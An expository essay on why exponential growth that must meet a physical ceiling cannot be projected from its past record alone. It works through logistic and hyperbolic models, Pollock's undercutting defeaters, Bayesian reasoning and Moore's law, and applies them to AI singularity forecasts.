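# Why exponential growth that must meet a physical limit cannot be projected from its past alone

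## Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Forecasters often take a quantity that has grown steadily for a long time, such as a population, the number of working scientists or the speed of computers, and extend its curve into the future. According to the ceiling argument, something physical (food, people, energy) must stop the growth at some level, so past growth alone cannot show that it will continue. The mathematics behind this objection dates from the 1830s and began with human populations. Today the objection comes up mostly in arguments about artificial intelligence, where some forecasters expect AI systems to design better AI systems at an accelerating pace, which many of them call "the singularity."

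How much the objection weakens a forecast depends on which curve the forecaster has drawn and how far up that curve the forecast must reach.

### Three rules of growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. Money in an account at fixed interest grows this way. If x is the quantity and t is time, the rule is

dx/dt = rx

where dx/dt is the speed at which x grows and r is the constant rate. The solution is x = x₀e^(rt), with x₀ the starting value and e about 2.718. The doubling time never changes: it is about 0.69 divided by r. Anyone who waits long enough will see x pass any level at all, but on every particular date x is still finite.

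Logistic growth adds a ceiling, K, which the quantity cannot pass:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

The expression in brackets is the fraction of K still unused. While x is tiny compared with K, this fraction is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x approaches K, the fraction falls toward zero, and so does growth. The solution is x = Kx₀/(x₀ + (K − x₀)e^(−rt)), which traces the S-curve. Absolute growth, the number of units added per year, peaks at the inflection point, where x = K/2. The percentage growth rate falls from the first day, though very slowly at first.

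In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises in proportion to the quantity:

dx/dt = kx²

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate doubles whenever x doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013) uses this pattern to identify hyperbolic growth. The solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). At t = 1/(kx₀), called the finite-time singularity, the denominator reaches zero and the formula gives infinity. If the first doubling takes five years, the next takes two and a half and the one after that takes one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Past that date, the formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population or a computer.

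The table starts all three at 1, with r and k both set at 0.1 per year and a logistic ceiling of 100.

| Years | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.67 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.39 | 6.95 | none |
| 40 | 54.6 | 35.5 | none |
| 60 | 403 | 80.3 | none |
| 100 | 22,026 | 99.6 | none |

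After ten years the exponential and logistic values still differ by less than 2 percent, although the exponential will eventually pass 22,000 and the logistic will level off below 100. The hyperbolic curve diverges from both almost immediately and reaches 100 in under ten years, while the exponential takes 46.

### Why growth charts look straight

Forecasters usually plot growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances represent multiplication by equal factors, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Taking logarithms of the exponential solution gives ln x = ln x₀ + rt, a straight line with slope r. For raw data, the University of Leicester's *Mathematical Theory for Social Scientists* defines the exponential growth rate over one period as the logarithm of the later value minus the logarithm of the earlier one, so if the rate is constant, the logarithm rises by the same amount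 every period.

On such a chart, the slope of a curve at any moment is its percentage growth rate. For a logistic curve, the slope is r(1 − x/K). When the quantity is at 1 percent of its ceiling, the slope is 1 percent below r, too small a difference to see on the chart. At 10 percent of the ceiling, the slope is 10 percent below r. This is why the two patterns are, in the Mathematical Association of America's words, "virtually identical" while the population is small relative to K.

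Logistic growth resembles exponential growth for a long time. The logistic curve in the table reaches its inflection point of 50, half its limit, after about 46 years, when the exponential stands at 99. On a logarithmic chart, the logistic curve is then one doubling below the exponential's straight line, which is about 6 percent of the chart's height if the vertical axis covers five orders of magnitude. The slope has halved by then, which a careful reader would see at the right-hand edge, but most of the earlier line still looks straight. Hyperbolic growth is recognizable much sooner because its slope on this chart is kx, which increases with x and bends the line upward.

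### What people mean by "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite value, as the hyperbolic formula does at year ten. Heinz von Foerster's formula for world population had one on November 13, 2026, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960). Some arguments about computers use the same sum. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, imagined that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on the computers. Two years after these programs match human designers, their speed doubles. The next doubling then takes one year, the one after that six months, and the intervals keep halving, so together they add up to four years.

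In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers quotes this argument and describes a point where speed and intelligence go to infinity as a singularity in a "very strict" sense. He does not expect such a point to occur. Relativity and quantum mechanics, or a finite supply of energy alone, would eventually stop the doublings.

Other writers use "singularity" to mean that change will become too fast or too strange to foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules," because minds greater than human ones would be driving events. Vinge saw the mathematician John von Neumann as a forerunner, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. A machine well above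 human ability would be enough to put events beyond human foresight, without anything becoming infinite.

Vinge also described how the forecast could fail. A minority at a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Progress in hardware could then level off in the early 2000s, leaving powerful machines that never "wake up." This ceiling would threaten the forecast because it lies below the level of the brain, whereas one far above that level would not.

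The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a passage that Vinge and Chalmers both reprint, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The passage gives no growth rate and does not mention infinity. Chalmers takes this explosion as the core sense of "singularity." By his rough measure, a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, likewise requires only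 "rapid and accelerating AI progress."

Any physical limit, however high, rules out infinite speed or intelligence. The events Vinge and Good described require a great deal of growth, but not infinite growth, so a limit rules them out only if it is too low. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky included this condition in the strong version of the intelligence explosion claim, in which self-improvement produces minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones "before it hits physical limits." The existence of physical limits alone therefore does not contradict that claim.

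The same essay cites an old list of questions and answers from the Extropians, a futurist movement, which defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. That is the inflection point of an S-curve. This definition makes the slowdown part of the Singularity, though Yudkowsky complained, fairly, that it came with no argument about why the moment would matter.

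### From Verhulst to a slogan

In the early nineteenth century, most writers on population followed Thomas Malthus in assuming that populations tend to grow exponentially. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet believed that the obstacles to growth increase as a population grows faster. His follower Pierre-François Verhulst expressed this idea as an equation. ThatsMaths' *The Logistic Map* (2023) dates the logistic model to 1838, and *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, by Garrison, Morton and Norman, traces the word "logistic" to Verhulst's paper of 1845. In that paper, Verhulst modified the equation so that growth is exponential at first and becomes logistic only after a definite time.

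In 1846, Verhulst also estimated an upper limit for Belgium's population of 9.4 million, assuming that the obstacles to growth increase with the ratio of excess population to total population. Belgium's actual population in 1967 was 9,581,000, according to the University of St Andrews. Belgium presumably has some limit, but it was not 9.4 million, and most of a century or more could pass before anyone found out. The American biologist Raymond Pearl rediscovered the equation in 1920 while studying the population of the United States. *Pierre-François Verhulst and the logistic law of population*, a history of the subject, describes the approach as now obsolete for predicting human populations.

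Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, extended the objection from populations to knowledge. His 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science* measured science by counting scientists, journals and papers. According to the review in The New York Review of Books, science had doubled every ten to fifteen years for almost three hundred years, and trained scientific workers already made up about 2 percent of the labor force. Price remarked that another two orders of magnitude of growth would require "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population." In the same passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*, he put "scientific doomsday" less than a century away.

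Growing from 2 percent of the labor force to all of it would multiply the number of scientists by fifty. That is about 5.6 doublings, which would take between 56 and 85 years at ten to fifteen years each. Price did not have to guess at a ceiling, because the number of scientists cannot exceed the population, whose size was known. For the number of scientists, his remark is therefore stronger than a general reminder that growth ends, but it is less clear whether it applies to what scientists produce. The physicist David Goodstein (1994), in *The Big Crunch*, argued that the expansion of science had stopped about 25 years earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, however, compared a later estimate of published papers with Price's curve for physics abstracts and found the two closely alike.

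Others soon applied the S-curve to nearly everything. In *The Step to Man*, the biophysicist John Platt (1965) cited Price and argued that travel, weapons, computers and much else were already nearing their plateaus. Platt reasoned in much the same way about travel and computers, but his forecast for travel has held up better. Jets carried passengers at 600 miles an hour then, and they still do. For computers, Platt reported that designers could see a further speedup of 10 or 100 times, and warned that the speed of light set a limit "no longer very far off." Computers kept getting faster for decades, in large part by carrying out many operations at once, which a limit on signal speed does not prevent.

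Theodore Modis later applied the objection to singularity forecasts such as those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a "law of accelerating returns" to keep technology growing exponentially. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis notes that exponential and logistic curves fit the early record about equally well, and adds that logistic growth is the norm in nature. This is a reason to expect logistic growth that the early record doesn't provide, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is.

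*All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls exponentials "always the wrong model" for growth because every growing thing draws on finite resources, even if the only limit is what the Hubble volume (roughly the observable universe) contains. On this view, long-run growth looks exponential because it is a series of S-curves, each building on the last, and eventually there will be no new ones to add.

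The slogan is safe in claiming that growth ends, but the curve is not guaranteed to be an S. In an earlier study of one scientific field, Price had found that the number of papers doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880, then grew linearly without leveling off. The 1963 book also described curves that swing wildly as they near a ceiling, and curves that start growing again from the old ceiling. The LessWrong author concedes that growth to date "looks like a flat line" next to the growth that is possible, and asks modelers to include the inputs that drive growth and the rate at which those inputs run out. Price could do this with a census, but it is not obvious what one would count for the ability of AI systems.

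## The ceiling argument, premise by premise

Derek de Solla Price could take his ceiling from a census, but most people who appeal to a ceiling have no such figure. They argue only that a ceiling exists, and they direct the argument at an inference so common that forecasters rarely write it out:

> The quantity has doubled every d years for as long as anyone has measured it. Therefore it will go on doubling every d years.

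In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that if exponential progress continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that continued progress of this kind is "not certain, but now has a decade-long track record supporting it."

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the same inference about AI capability. It fits an exponential to measurements from 2019 to 2025, finds a doubling time of seven months, and extends the curve to 2030. By then, after between seven and eight more doublings, AI would be about 200 times as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5. The paper also describes exponential growth as "ultimately unsustainable." The two claims are consistent, since 2030 may well come before the growth becomes unsustainable, but a curve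 fitted to the past cannot show that the growth will last until then.

### The argument in five steps

In the ceiling argument against the inference, "bend" means the point at which growth falls clearly below the old exponential. On a logistic curve, the inflection point can be treated as the bend.

1. There is a ceiling, a level K that the quantity cannot pass.
2. A quantity that doubled every d years without end would pass every level, including K. So "it always doubles every d years" is false, and the curve must bend at some date.
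3. The record so far fits about equally well with a bend soon and a bend much later.
4. A record that fits two possibilities equally well gives no reason to prefer one to the other.
5. So the record alone cannot show whether the bend will come soon or much later.

The ceiling has to apply to the quantity on the chart. A chip contains only so many atoms, so the number of transistors on it has a ceiling. A price in dollars has no ceiling, because a currency can keep losing value indefinitely. An index of AI ability could have a ceiling or not, depending on how researchers construct the scale.

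If a quantity has a ceiling K, it can't keep doubling forever. Steady doubling from a level x₀ reaches K after log₂(K/x₀) doublings. Even a ceiling a trillion times higher than today's level is about 40 doublings away, or 80 years at one doubling every two years. An upper bound on K therefore gives a date by which steady doubling must have ended. It may end much earlier, for reasons that have little to do with physics. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 kilometers an hour since ramjets reached their limit, because nobody had the will to develop anything better.

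The argument depends mostly on the claim that the record fits both a near bend and a distant one. For example, two quantities could each follow a logistic curve and double every two years, with one at 1 percent of its ceiling and the other at a trillionth. The first would reach its inflection point in about 13 years and the second in about 80. Yet their percentage growth rates today would differ by only one part in a hundred, and few measurements of technology or population are that precise. The claim stops being true once growth has visibly slowed, so it needs checking for each trend. Researchers dispute whether it holds for AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits curves that level off and places the inflection point for reasoning ability in the near future, while the projection to 2030 above includes no bend.

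Some forecasters would also reject the inference that if two curves fit the data equally well, we have no reason to prefer either. Scientists usually prefer the simpler curve, and an exponential needs only a starting value and a rate, while a logistic curve also needs a ceiling. Ord (2026) defends such simple models in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writing that an exponential often describes the start of a compounding process very closely and that a model may have "a finite domain of applicability."

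This is a good reason to use an exponential while the quantity is far below its ceiling, but simplicity cannot show how long the exponential will hold, because "exponential until 2035" and "exponential until 2060" are equally simple. The only simpler hypothesis is an exponential that never ends, which the ceiling rules out.

### Three conclusions people draw

People who accept the argument tend to draw one of three conclusions from it:

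- The trend will end at some time.
- The record does not show when.
- The trend will end soon, or before it reaches some named level.

The ceiling means that the trend will end, and the five steps show that the date cannot be determined from the record. They do not imply that the end is near, because all five hold for both quantities in the example above, where one curve bends in 13 years and the other in 80.

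To conclude that a trend will end soon, a critic also needs a premise about how high the ceiling is and how quickly the quantity is approaching it. Price had such a premise for the number of scientists, as did Verhulst for the population of Belgium, which grew past the ceiling he had estimated.

Economists know the claim that the trend will eventually end as Stein's law: "If something cannot go on forever, it will stop." Herbert Stein, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Presidents Nixon and Ford, called the law a "remarkable conclusion" in testimony to a congressional committee in January 1986. Barry Popik's *"If something cannot go on forever, it will stop" (Stein's Law)* includes the testimony in its collection of early printed uses. In a book published that year, Stein added that people who did only what they could go on doing forever "will never do very much."

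Stein used the law to argue against urgency, since the trend was certain to end. Stein (1997) explained that it arose from a discussion of the balance-of-payments deficit, as a reply to people who thought that because the deficit could not last, someone had to stop it, perhaps at once. People often quote the law for nearly the opposite purpose, to suggest that a trend is about to break. The quotation site WIST also lists a remark, marked as only attributed to Stein, that economists are "not so good at saying when it will stop."

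Both sides in disputes about the singularity usually accept that growth will end. *The Singularity Is Far*, an essay critical of Ray Kurzweil, acknowledges that he knows every exponential is "just a sigmoid (or some other curve) in disguise." Kurzweil expects current trends to continue more or less unabated until they hit fundamental physical limits, while the essay is "much less sanguine." Because they disagree about when growth will end, pointing out that it must end doesn't settle the dispute.

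The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in a comment on *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a CITP post by the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten. Christiano agreed that insurmountable limits will eventually stop growth, and that progress will almost certainly slow before then. He argued that the open question is whether technology has already reached its limits or still has room to grow by 10 percent a year, or 100 percent.

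Astral Codex Ten calls the slogan that all exponentials become sigmoids "technically true," but objects that the bend need not come "at the exact moment you're doing your analysis." In the post's examples, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline in countries with falling birth rates was about to level off, but the rates mostly kept falling. Year after year, official forecasters expected solar power deployment to level off, but it kept growing. These forecasters were right that the trends could not last, but that gave them no reason to expect the change in the following year.

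The post concludes that anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level has to explain why. That is fair, because a claim about whether AI will reach a particular level needs a premise about the ceiling. But a forecaster who claims that AI *will* reach that level needs one too.

### Undercutting and rebutting

Philosophers can describe precisely an argument that removes the support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock studied inferences that make a conclusion reasonable but allow us to retract it when we learn something new. He called information that forces us to retract a conclusion a "defeater" and distinguished two kinds.

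A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. If someone has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white, a single black swan rebuts the conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. In Pollock's example, Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white. Simon, whom the listener trusts, then warns that Herbert is incompetent. The listener no longer has a reason to believe the report, but has no new reason to think it false, because an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

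Pollock defined an undercutter as a reason to deny that an argument's premises would be true only if its conclusion were. In a growth projection, the premise might be that a quantity has doubled every two years since 1980, and the conclusion that it will keep doing so until 2040. If the doubling were going to stop in 2035, the record would look the same today. The premise would therefore be true even if the conclusion were false, which meets Pollock's condition.

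The ceiling rebuts the claim that the quantity will double forever, just as a black swan rebuts "all swans are white," but hardly anyone makes that claim. Hackaday (2015) remarked that even when Gordon Moore first described the growth of chips in 1965, nobody would have assumed it could last forever. Forecasts stop at some year or level, and the ceiling argument is an undercutting objection to them.

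A forecaster therefore cannot answer the argument by pointing out how long the trend has lasted. Pollock noted that rebuttal is symmetrical. If one reliable witness reports rain and another reports none, each gives a reason to doubt the other, and the listener should withhold belief. The ceiling argument undercuts the inference from the past trend, and undercutting is not symmetrical. Fifty years of doubling are no evidence against a ceiling, nor do they show that the record would look different if growth were about to slow. To defend the inference, the forecaster has to dispute one of the argument's five steps.

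The forecast may also survive on other grounds, because under Pollock's rules a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. In *Singularity Objections*, McCabe (2008) answered the complaint that "Extrapolation of graphs doesn't prove anything" by citing brain scanning, brain simulation and evolutionary programming as separate routes to AI. Those routes were speculative, and McCabe still relied on computers becoming more powerful. But the form of the reply is sound, so a critic would have to examine each route on its merits.

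Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, compared doubts about AI progress in 2025 with early reactions to Covid-19. According to PPC Land, he argued that extrapolating exponential trends had made the scale of the coming pandemic obvious long before most commentators accepted it. The extrapolations were right even though an epidemic has a ceiling, since it eventually runs out of people to infect. But they had more support than past growth alone, because epidemiologists can estimate how fast a disease spreads and how many people are still susceptible. From this they can estimate how many doublings remain, and nobody has an equivalent estimate for AI. With 1,000 cases in a country of 60 million, for example, almost sixteen doublings remain before everyone has caught the disease, so a forecast of five more is fairly safe unless people change their behavior.

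The philosopher Scott Sturgeon objected to Pollock's account, arguing that an undercutter works only in combination with a person's beliefs about what their own belief is based on. Casullo (2018) defended Pollock in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*. The two views have much the same practical implications for growth forecasts. The ceiling argument challenges a forecast of more doublings if it is based on past doublings, but not if it is based on, for example, factories already under construction.

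### The same argument in probabilities

Forecasts are usually a matter of degree, although undercutting sounds all-or-nothing. Let T be the date of the bend. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, multiplies the prior probability of each possible date by the probability of seeing the actual record if that date were correct. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

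Suppose that every bend date later than today makes the record equally likely. Bend dates earlier than today drop out, because the curve has not bent. For any later date t, this leaves

P(T = t | record) = P(T = t) / P(T > today)

The divisor is the same for every later date, so the relative odds of those dates do not change. If a bend in 2040 was twice as probable as one in 2060 before anyone looked at the data, it is still twice as probable afterward.

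Suppose, for example, that the bend must come during one of the first 20 doublings, and that each is equally likely. If ten doublings pass without a bend, it must come in one of the remaining ten, each with a chance of 1 in 10. The chance that the next doubling will finish without a bend is then 9 in 10. After 15 doublings without a bend, that chance falls to 4 in 5.

| Doublings completed without a bend | Chance that the next one also finishes without a bend | Chance that the first 18 all finish without a bend |
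|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
| 5 | 14 in 15 | 2 in 15 |
| 10 | 9 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
| 15 | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

In the middle column, the longer the trend has lasted, the less likely it is to survive its next doubling, because fewer of the possible bend dates remain. Most people expect the opposite from a track record.

In the right-hand column, by contrast, the chance of reaching a fixed level, 18 doublings above the start, quadruples as the record lengthens. The record therefore gives some support to a forecast that the quantity will reach a given level, because each completed doubling removes one way of falling short. But it is not evidence for a bend at the nineteenth doubling over one at the twelfth while both still lie ahead.

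These numbers depend heavily on the starting assumption. If the bend were equally likely at each of 100 doublings, the chance of completing the eleventh after ten had passed would be 89 in 90. With only 12 possible doublings, it would be 1 in 2. If there were no last possible doubling and every doubling carried the same 1-in-20 risk of a bend, the chance of completing the next one would stay at 19 in 20 however long the trend had lasted. The chance of completing five more would be about 77 percent, compared with 50 percent after ten doublings in the original example. Under other assumptions, such as Lindy's law, the chance rises with the length of the record. Forecasters who hold these different assumptions have all seen the same ten doublings, so their disagreement comes entirely from what they believed about the bend beforehand, and they should be arguing about those beliefs.

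The assumption of equal likelihood is only approximate. A logistic curve bends gradually, so a bend due very soon would already have slowed growth a little. A record with no sign of slowing is therefore some evidence against a bend in the next doubling or two, and how strong that evidence is depends on how precise the data are. The record provides almost no evidence about whether the bend will come after ten doublings or twenty.

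### How it differs from Hume and Goodman

The ceiling argument may seem to be just the old philosophical problem of induction applied to charts. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies conclusions about things we have not yet experienced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that he considered two types of argument and rejected both. A demonstrative argument, which works by logic alone, yields the wrong kind of conclusion. A probable argument, which reasons from experience, would be circular because it already assumes that experience is a guide to what comes next.

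The ceiling argument differs from Hume's problem of induction, which applies to every inference from past to future, including the expectation that bread will be nourishing tomorrow. If the argument were only a case of Hume's problem, forecasters could reasonably ignore it, since everyone has to rely on induction. But the ceiling argument relies on induction too. People believe that nothing will outrun light, or that a chip cannot hold more transistors than atoms, because physical laws have held in every test so far. A thoroughgoing skeptic about induction could not accept the first premise.

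Nelson Goodman's puzzle, from his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, is a closer analogy. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things examined before a certain future date and found green, and for things not examined by then that are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, growth data from before 2040 can fit "doubles every two years" and "doubles every two years until 2040, then levels off" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different growth after 2040.

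Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched because people have used it in many successful predictions and have never used "grue." That may be enough for emeralds, because nobody has any reason to think that the next batch will be blue. But it doesn't help with a quantity that has a ceiling, because the well-entrenched hypothesis, that the quantity always doubles, is false, and some hypothesis of the "until" kind must be true. A jeweler who knew that every emerald first examined after some unknown date would be blue could conclude from more green emeralds that the date had not yet come, but not how far off it was.

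A forecaster can weaken the claim from "always" to "usually." Pollock allowed inferences from a high probability to a particular case. For example, most objects fall when people let go of them, so these keys will fall. Similarly, most doublings in any long run of growth lead to another, so this one probably will too. That is a reasonable argument for one more doubling, but it gets weaker with each additional doubling the forecast requires. A forecast of seven or eight more, such as the projection to 2030, needs other support.

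### Would the argument have been wrong about Moore's law?

The most natural objection is that the same argument would have led people to dismiss decades of growth that did happen. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year until it reached 65,000 in 1975, and he was right. A critic in 1975 could have gone through all five steps. Atoms have a definite size, so there is a ceiling, and ten years of data fit a bend in 1980 as well as a bend in 2010. But according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, chip architects report that progress fell slightly below the predicted pace only from around 2010. At one doubling every two years, the 35 years from 1975 to 2010 contain about 17 doublings, a further increase of more than 100,000 times.

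In 1975 the argument supported two correct conclusions, that the growth would end at some time and that ten years of doubling did not show when. A critic who also predicted an end by 1980 would have been wrong, but only because they added a date that was not part of the argument.

Moore's own experience is a better example for the ceiling argument than for the objection. In 1975, just after his forecast of yearly doubling had come true, he changed it to a doubling every two years. Extending the earlier rate would have given a 1,024-fold increase over the next decade, while his new rate gave a 32-fold increase. His original forecast had also relied on more than the record, including premises about what caused the growth and how far away the limits were. Slashdot's *We're Not Prepared For the End of Moore's Law*, quoting MIT Technology Review, describes the original case as an economic one: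 putting more transistors on a chip made each of them cheaper, and Moore could see plenty of room for further engineering advances.

Others did predict the end too early. Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated* looks back at such warnings from 1996 and 2004 and compares belief in an imminent "wall" to a conspiracy theory. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* argues that doubts are to be expected when engineers can foresee a technical barrier, although the industry repeatedly broke through such barriers. The 2004 warnings were partly right, though. Hackaday dates the leveling-off of processor clock speeds and single-threaded performance to that year, while the number of transistors per chip kept rising. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* points out that the law's meaning has changed repeatedly, which makes it hard to judge anyone's prediction.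 In 2022 the head of Nvidia considered the law dead and the head of Intel disagreed.

IEEE Spectrum also describes Moore's law as a "self-fulfilling prophecy," because companies worked to keep up with it for fear of falling behind their competitors. This is a more serious challenge to the ceiling argument, because if a long run of doublings persuades companies to pay for the next one, past growth does make further growth more likely. But the evidence for this effect comes from companies' plans and spending, which a chart of transistor counts doesn't show, and the effect doesn't change how many doublings physics allows.

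A defender of extrapolation could count successful predictions, but the count would only restate the original record. Felten, using a doubling time of 18 months, credits Moore's law with about 33 doublings in fifty years. Anyone who had predicted one more doubling each time would have been right repeatedly, while anyone following the ceiling argument would have doubted each prediction. That record is equally compatible with a bend at the thirty-fourth doubling and at the fiftieth. A tally across many different trends, including those that ended early, would be new evidence.

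A harder version of the objection does not depend on chips. Pollock describes a person standing between two clock towers who reads 2:45 on one, turns around, and reads 2:45 on the other. To conclude that the clocks agree, the person must assume that the first clock has not changed much in the meantime, while knowing that it will change eventually. If the certainty of eventual change ruled out this inference, nobody could compare two clocks this way.

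The comparison is safe because a clock shows 2:45 for a minute, so the chance that it changes during the second it takes to turn around is about 1 in 60. Someone who turned around after half a minute would be wrong about half the time. Growth forecasts likewise become riskier the further ahead they reach. In the example with 20 possible doublings, after ten have passed, a forecast of one more has a 90 percent chance of being right, a forecast of five more has a 50 percent chance, and a forecast of ten more is certain to be wrong.

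## Why early data do not show where the ceiling is

The argument that past growth cannot reveal the ceiling works only while the data fit an early slowdown about as well as a late one. For a logistic curve, a few lines of algebra show that this holds for most of the doublings before the ceiling.

### The gap between the curves

Let E be the exponential that a logistic curve follows at the very beginning, when x is negligible next to K. The logistic solution is then equivalent to

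1/x = 1/E + 1/K

Multiplying by x gives 1 = x/E + x/K, which rearranges to

(E − x)/E = x/K

The logistic curve falls below its matching exponential by a fraction equal to the share of the ceiling that the quantity has reached. The gap is 1 percent when the quantity is at 1 percent of the ceiling, and it grows to 10 percent when the quantity is at 10 percent, which leaves room for only about 3.3 more doublings.

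| Share of ceiling reached, and gap below the exponential | Growth left | Doublings left | Original doubling times until the inflection point | Error that hides the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 10.0 | factor of 1.001 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 | 6.6 | factor of 1.01 |
| 5% | 20-fold | 4.3 | 4.2 | factor of 1.05 |
| 10% | 10-fold | 3.3 | 3.2 | factor of 1.11 |
| 13% | 7.7-fold | 2.9 | 2.7 | factor of 1.15 |
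| 25% | 4-fold | 2.0 | 1.6 | factor of 1.33 |
| 50% | 2-fold | 1.0 | 0 | factor of 2 |

A quantity that starts at a millionth of its ceiling is about 20 doublings below it. If its growth is logistic, slowing as it nears the ceiling, it stays within 10 percent of a pure exponential for more than 16 of those doublings.

Early growth rates don't show where the ceiling is either. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints a 1925 address in which the statistician G. Udny Yule said the logistic curve's fundamental property is that percentage growth falls in a straight line as the population rises. In principle, a forecaster can plot percentage growth against population, extend the line to zero growth and read off the ceiling. But when the population is at 1 percent of the ceiling, all the data lie in the first hundredth of that line, so a tiny error in its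 slope changes the estimated ceiling a lot.

### What measurement error hides

Suppose that any reading may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Even a reading that happens to be exactly right fits the exponential until the exponential is twice as high as the logistic curve. This happens when the logistic curve reaches half the ceiling, with only one doubling left. If readings may be wrong by a factor of f, the slowdown cannot be detected from such a reading until x/K, the fraction of the ceiling reached, is 1 − 1/f.

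A forecaster has to estimate the exponential's growth rate from the same early data that might show a ceiling. A slightly lower estimate can account for part of the gap between exponential growth and growth that is slowing toward a limit, so the ceiling is harder to detect than it would be if the forecaster already knew the exponential.

Averaging a hundred readings from about the same time cuts an error of a factor of two to about 7 percent, if their errors are independent. But the gap halves with each doubling further back, so seeing the bend one doubling sooner requires half the error and therefore four times as many readings. Seeing it at 1 percent of the ceiling instead of 10 percent takes a hundred times as many. Old readings, from when the quantity was at a thousandth of its ceiling, help to fit the exponential but barely constrain K. If the measurement method drifts over the years,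 the drift can look like a bend or hide one, however many readings there are.

Good data can still set a lower limit on the ceiling. Suppose averaging has reduced the uncertainty in the gap to 5 percentage points. If the measured gap is 10 percent, the true gap is between 5 and 15 percent, and the ceiling is between about 7 and 20 times the present level. If the measured gap is 1 percent, the true gap is between zero and 6 percent, so the ceiling is at least 17 times the present level, but the data set no upper limit on it.

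So a precise record with no visible bend supports a forecast of a few more doublings if the curve is logistic. Some other curves stay close to the exponential until nearer the ceiling. The Richards curve, which epidemiologists often use, replaces x/K in the growth equation with a power of x/K. If the power is four, the quantity is only 1.6 percent below the exponential when it reaches half its ceiling.

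### Modis's knee

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis uses this gap to argue against the singularity. He measures it as a percentage of the logistic value, which gives x/(K − x), so his figures are slightly higher than those above. He expects most readers to agree that a gap of 15 percent would be impossible to overlook. By his measure, the gap reaches 15 percent when the quantity is at 13 percent of its ceiling and can still grow by a factor of between seven and eight.

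Ray Kurzweil writes of the "knee" of an exponential, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis points out that an exponential has no knee, and that the apparent one moves when the chart's vertical scale changes. He therefore redefines the knee as the moment when a process that still looks exponential begins to have a very serious impact on society. He argues that this must happen between about 10 percent and 13 percent of the ceiling, because earlier the process is still as vulnerable as a seedling, and later its growth no longer looks exponential. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis concludes that any trend now approaching its knee can grow by a further factor of 7 to 10, and that he cannot think of one for which this would be a particular concern.

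His real cases support the rule less than he suggests. He puts the knee for cumulative US oil production in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses, at about 7 percent of the ceiling. That is below his lower limit and raises the remaining growth to a factor of 14. An exponential fitted the oil data about as well as a logistic curve until 1951, when cumulative production was at around 20 percent of the ceiling. For Moore's law, he takes Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips, which means at most an eightfold increase, and deduces that chips were at 12.5 percent of their ceiling. Because this ceiling is assumed, the case cannot be evidence that knees occur near 10 percent.

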